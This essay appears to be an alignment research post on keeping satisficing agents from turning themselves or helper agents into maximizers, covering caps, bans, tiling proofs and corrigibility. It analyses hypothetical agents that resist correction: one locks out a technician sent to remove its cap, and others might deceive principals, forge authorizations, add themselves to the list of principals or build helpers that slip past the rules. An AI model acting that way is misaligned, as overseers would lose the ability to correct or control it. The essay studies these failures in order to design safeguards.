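A commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* described a satisficer as an agent whose utility includes a negative term for disruption and effort. This term penalizes what a maximizer does, so nobody has to define a maximizer. But large payoffs can outweigh it too. In the earlier example, running the machine takes 100 units of effort and a maximizing successor uses about 10,000,000. Bringing the successor's score below the target of 9 requires a penalty of about 0.09 clips per unit, which takes 9 clips off the machine's score and leaves 0.5. The machine is acceptable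 only if the penalty is 0.005 or less, and at 0.005 the successor is still worth 850,000. The designer would have to lower the target as well, and would need to know all these figures to choose a penalty and target that work. With a penalty of 0.1 and a target of −1, staying scores −0.5 and passes, while the maximizer scores about −100,000 and fails.

### A preference that ranks second

A second-rank preference avoids this arithmetic because the agent never trades clips against the cap. It first discards every option worth less than 9, then picks one that keeps the cap if any remain. Vaniver's ideal rule has the same structure but considers effort and side effects instead of the cap. An agent with a second-rank preference for the cap can still accept improvements that leave the cap in place, unlike an agent that keeps its present design by default.

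In the running example, staying and becoming a maximizer both reach the target, but only staying keeps the cap, so the agent stays. It would stay even if becoming a maximizer were worth 900 billion clips. With the worn machine, staying is worth only 8.5 clips, which misses the target, so the agent discards it before the preference has any effect. A flat ban would instead remove the maximizer from the list before the agent looks at expected clips.

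| Addition to the satisficer | Good machine (staying is worth 9.5) | Worn machine (staying is worth 8.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Permits both | Becomes a maximizer |
| Penalty of 500,000 clips | Permits both | Becomes a maximizer |
| Penalty of 1,000,000 clips | Stays | Neither option reaches 9 |
| Second-rank preference | Stays | Becomes a maximizer |
| Ban | Stays | Stays, and misses its target |

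The second-rank preference would also fail to stop Sally, the game-show contestant, from becoming a maximizer if her only other choice were to stay as she is. It would stop her if she could raise her target to 10 instead, since she would then reach 9 on average and still have a cap. So a designer can make the preference more reliable by giving the agent other ways to recover, such as repairing a worn part. The ban works without such alternatives. With the worn machine, it leaves expected output half a clip below the target, which most principals would gladly accept.

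It is harder to decide how sure the agent must be that an option will keep the cap. If it always takes the acceptable option most likely to keep the cap, it becomes a maximizer of that probability and may put unlimited effort into guarding its own code. If any probability of at least 99% is enough, it is a satisficer about the cap as well as about clips, and is indifferent between a 99% and a 99.9999% chance of keeping the cap. This indifference seems the less serious fault, at least for an agent that makes few such decisions.

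### Dropping the preference before the cap

Suppose the second-rank preference is only for options that leave the cap in place, and the agent judges each modification by the version of itself that immediately results. Someone offers it a modification that deletes this preference and changes nothing else. The resulting agent would still have its cap and still expect 9.5 clips, so the preference gives the agent no reason to refuse. The agent is then an ordinary satisficer, and when the next offer is to remove the cap, it permits that too, without having broken its rule at either step.

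A preference for keeping the cap slows its loss but doesn't prevent it, because the agent can delete the preference. Suppose the agent repeatedly picks at random from 20 acceptable options. At first, one of the 20 deletes the preference. Once the preference is gone, one of the 20 turns the agent into a maximizer. The other options affect neither the preference nor the cap. After 50 picks, the agent has a 72% chance of having become a maximizer, compared with 92% if it had started without the preference.

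Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, consider it implausible that a desirable property will usually persist in isolation, because any argument that it persists will rely on other properties of the agent, which must also persist.

One remedy is a clause that protects itself. For the paperclip agent, it would have to be something like "Prefer options after which I, my successors and my helpers all keep the cap and keep this whole clause." The clause has to cover itself because a separate preference for keeping the first would need a third to protect it, and so on. A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggested a restriction of this kind, under which agents that act only on proofs would never create a successor lacking the same restrictions. The commenter also noted a drawback, that no later agent in the series could improve its fundamental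 logic.

Another remedy is to make the preference apply to the whole future and have the agent forecast realistically what its successors will do. The agent then sees that deleting the preference would leave only an 8% chance of still having a cap after 50 further occasions, while retaining it would keep the cap safe. It rejects the deletion to preserve the cap, much as a maximizer protects its utility function to get more paperclips. But an agent that looks only ten steps ahead could accept a successor that will drop the cap at the eleventh step.

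A self-protecting clause requires less foresight because the agent only has to read the next version of its code. This is also a weakness, because the agent could leave the clause intact and change the file that defines "cap", or the part of the program that checks for the clause. A foresighted agent would notice where this led, but a short-sighted one would need the clause to list everything it depends on, and the list is likely to have gaps.

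### What a ban has to cover

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong writes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless "exceedingly well programmed criteria" stop them from using any variant of the rewrite. The discussion under the post describes a ban on unleashing or becoming a maximizer as very tricky to code. One participant thought defining "safe" for a satisficer might be as hard as constructing a safe utility function, which would leave little reason to use a satisficer.

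The first difficulty is defining "maximizer". A ban on code that picks the highest expected utility would miss a satisficer that considers its options from the top down, and one that raises its target to 899,999. A ban on a maximizer's behavior has to specify the circumstances, because a maximizer with only enough wire for ten clips may behave just like the satisficer. Armstrong suggested in *Defining a limited satisficer* that the AI might develop a measure of optimization power that refers to no particular goal, and then keep itself low on that measure. This would catch both disguised maximizers, but no one knows how to construct the measure.

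He also suggested testing a satisficer by giving it hypothetical destructive powers, with no drawback to using them, to see whether it would use them. A designer could offer a proposed successor a simulated chance to make a billion clips. The test is worth running, but a pass is weak evidence of how an indifferent agent will act later, because its rule allows it to turn down the offer in the test and accept it afterward.

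Helpers make the ban even harder. Armstrong argued in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) that a limit on an agent doesn't automatically extend to the agents it creates. Kinniment's penalty on thinking has the same gap. Armstrong thought it almost impossible to define a helper. It might be a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. Even a pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer.

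His best attempt was to look for things that plan and react. A meteor heading for Earth would normally have a huge effect on the future, but planners would divert it, so the small effect of such accidents would reveal them. An AI could get around this by building helpers that don't react in whatever way the definition describes. *Tackling the subagent problem*, a 2016 follow-up, gives another example. Suppose a rule requires the AI to leave little influence behind if it stops running. The AI then has a reason to build powerful helpers that would carefully undo their own work if somebody destroyed the AI. These helpers would satisfy the rule and stay powerful for as long as the AI ran.

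Armstrong considered limits on overall impact more promising because they restrict what helpers can do even if the helpers are never identified. He warned that it would be bad to discover any gap in the definition of impact while helpers were still active.

A satisfied satisficer has no motive to look for such workarounds, so even a ban with gaps may hold for a long time, until the agent happens to pick a plan that uses one. With the worn machine, however, the ban gets in the way of reaching the target, and a helper that the definition doesn't cover may be the only acceptable option left. A ban with gaps is weakest in the same case as the second-rank preference.

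### Whether the agent can check a successor

The agent also has to find out whether a proposed successor breaks the ban. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied the underlying problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very like themselves, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

In the simplest version, an agent acts only when it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that works the same way. The successor will find proofs that its parent has never seen, so the parent can't check them one at a time. The parent has to trust the successor, which, as LessWrong's *Tiling agents* explains, means establishing in advance that whatever the successor proves will be true.

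The logician Martin Löb proved that a sufficiently strong proof system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements that the system can already prove. The parent therefore can't show in general that conclusions drawn from its own axioms are true, so it can't approve a successor that uses the same axioms. It could approve one with weaker axioms, but each generation would then have weaker axioms than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

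They found technical ways around it for agents that reason by logic alone. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the paper, says that finding a basic decision rule for self-modifying agents that reason with probabilities remained an open problem. Agents with limited computing power also lacked a good rule, because "maximization is impossible, satisficing is too weak", and the Gödel machine's criterion for swapping code leaves too much unspecified.

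According to the announcement, the reason to want proofs is that the risk of a catastrophic mistake shouldn't build up with every self-modification. It does build up if the agent relies on tests. If a test catches an uncapped successor 99% of the time and the agent considers 50 of them, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will get through. A proof carries no such risk at each step, as long as its axioms are true.

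One critic replied that the paper's model would probably never be relevant because there were so many other possible pictures of future AI. Yudkowsky answered that research has to start somewhere, and that someone who couldn't say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power would have no hope of building a chess player with limited power. The critic's doubt about the odds is reasonable, but the paper's question arises for any agent that has to approve a successor more capable than itself.

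Protecting a cap may take less than the paper requires. The paperclip agent only has to confirm that its successor has a cap, not trust everything the successor will ever conclude. If the successor is a copy with a faster chip, comparing the relevant lines of code might be enough. If it has a new architecture, with no line that states the target, the agent has to predict the successor's behavior again. A cautious agent could refuse every successor it can't read, but it would miss many useful improvements.

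Demski and colleagues study the probabilistic case, where Armstrong had noticed that Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle. They say a property tiles if the agent isn't motivated to change it. By this definition, the satisfied satisficer's cap already tiles, since the agent has no motive to remove it. This kind of tiling is weaker than reflective stability, which requires the agent to reject successors without the property.

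The same gap appears in their theorems, which they present as preliminary sketches. One shows that an updateless agent that picks the best complete policy at the outset never *strictly* prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. The proof matches every self-modifying policy with one that has the same outward effects without self-modification. A robot that might rewire itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to use the iron, then act as the rewired robot would have. The two policies are equally good, so the agent is indifferent between them.

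The proof also assumes that utility depends only on the agent's outward behavior. A preference for having a cap in one's code violates that assumption, because two agents that always act alike would get different utilities if only one had the cap. A designer who wanted to use the theorem would have to describe the cap purely in terms of behavior, which brings back the problem of defining a maximizer.

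### An agent that must never fall below its target

A designer might make the agent care about remaining satisfied, instead of protecting the cap directly, in the hope that it will avoid becoming a gambler. But as Armstrong warned, an agent that must never let its expectation fall below the target would blind itself or switch itself off, since any new information might lower that expectation.

It would do this even when the news was useful. Suppose the paperclip agent could repair a jam half the time. After finding a jam it would expect 5 clips, so looking at the machine would raise its overall average from 9.5 to

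0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 5 = 9.75.

The agent refuses to look even so, because 5 is below 9. It gives up a quarter of a clip to avoid bad news.

A commenter on *Agents that don't become maximisers* described how an agent could switch itself off permanently by arranging for its expected utility to be at the desired level if it destroys itself, and then destroying itself. The commenter wondered whether this might be a useful feature if people want AI systems that limit themselves. It might be useful in an agent that makes a single batch of clips, but not in one that has to watch over a power station.

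The same flaw can affect a preference for the cap. If an agent must never let its confidence that the cap is intact fall below 99%, it has a reason not to inspect its code or its helpers, because it might find the cap missing. The designer needs those inspections, so it is better for the agent to decide whether to inspect based on the average result it expects beforehand than on the worst result it might find.

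### When the principals want to change the cap

A satisfied satisficer without any of these additions doesn't mind if its principals remove its cap. Suppose they decide they need far more clips and send a technician to remove it. The agent could lock the technician out by giving up 0.3 clips, leaving 9.2. Both outcomes reach the target, but an agent with a second-rank preference for the cap strictly prefers to lock the technician out. It therefore fails the corrigibility condition of tolerating alterations, whereas the plain satisficer would have let the technician in at least some of the time. A penalty of a million clips makes the problem worse, because the technician's success would be worth −100,000 and the agent would have to prevent it to remain satisfied.

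The effect of the preference depends on its wording. If it only forbids the agent from becoming or building a maximizer through its own acts, the agent has no reason to stop a technician or a stranger from modifying it. A preference for having any cap at all could let the agent accept a target of a million clips, while a preference for a cap of exactly 9 would make it resist changes in both directions. A preference for a cap no higher than 9 seems the most useful, since it adds a reason to resist only increases. The agent would still reject a lower target that left it with fewer than nine expected clips, as the plain satisficer would.

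An agent that protects its cap also protects any mistake in it. Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he judges the result by the values he has now. An AI that can't recognize a picture of a dolphin will probably fix that fault as it improves itself, but it won't fix a mistaken value that it uses to judge the improvements. If a programmer meant nine clips in total but wrote nine clips a day, a more intelligent agent might understand what the programmer intended and still keep the cap as written.

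A commenter on Yudkowsky's page preferred to build systems that defer to what humans judge, or would judge on reflection, so that the systems would adopt better settings when people found them. Yudkowsky doubted that this solves the problem, because a system that predicts human judgments may learn a simple rule that fits them well in training but fails in an unusual case, possibly before anyone can react. That objection is strongest against systems that have to guess what people would want, and weaker when the principals can tell the agent to change a number.

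### Letting only authorized principals change the cap

The natural compromise is to have the agent protect its cap only against changes its principals haven't authorized. It would then let their technician in and keep the stranger out, which neither the plain satisficer nor the agent with an unconditional preference reliably does. The nearest published suggestion, in a short comment on *The subagent problem is really hard*, is that an AI should always ask permission before doing something new. Applying that rule to the cap creates other problems.

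Even with the clause, a satisfied agent is indifferent between keeping its cap and losing it with permission. It could do its job quietly, or it could first send the principals a glowing report that recommends making it a maximizer. Both plans reach the target and neither breaks the clause, so the choice again depends on the tie-breaking rule. The agent with the worn machine can reach 9 only by getting the principals' permission if the clause is a ban with an exception for authorized changes and no other repair is available. It then has a reason to persuade them, deceive them or forge a signature, unless the clause also says that permission obtained in these ways doesn't count.

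The principals might also actually give permission without knowing what they are approving. For example, they might approve a software update of ten thousand lines, one of which deletes the cap. Requiring the agent to get permission doesn't give it a reason to explain what the permission is for. The designer could require it to describe any effect on the cap in plain words and wait for a separate answer, but then someone has to specify what counts as an honest description.

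The agent must also store a list of its principals, which creates another two-step loophole. If the clause protects the cap but not the list, the agent can add itself to the list and then authorize its own rewrite. Freezing the list would close the loophole, but nobody could correct the agent once everyone on the list had retired. Letting the current principals change the list is more practical, but someone who stole one principal's password could then remove the cap and the real principals.

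Helpers need the same clause. Armstrong observes that a corrigible agent has no present desire to create helpers that will obey its *future* preferences. If the principals lower the target from 9 to 5 next month, the agent may comply while the helpers it built today keep working toward 9. The clause would have to require every helper to answer to the same principals, which again depends on a workable definition of a helper.
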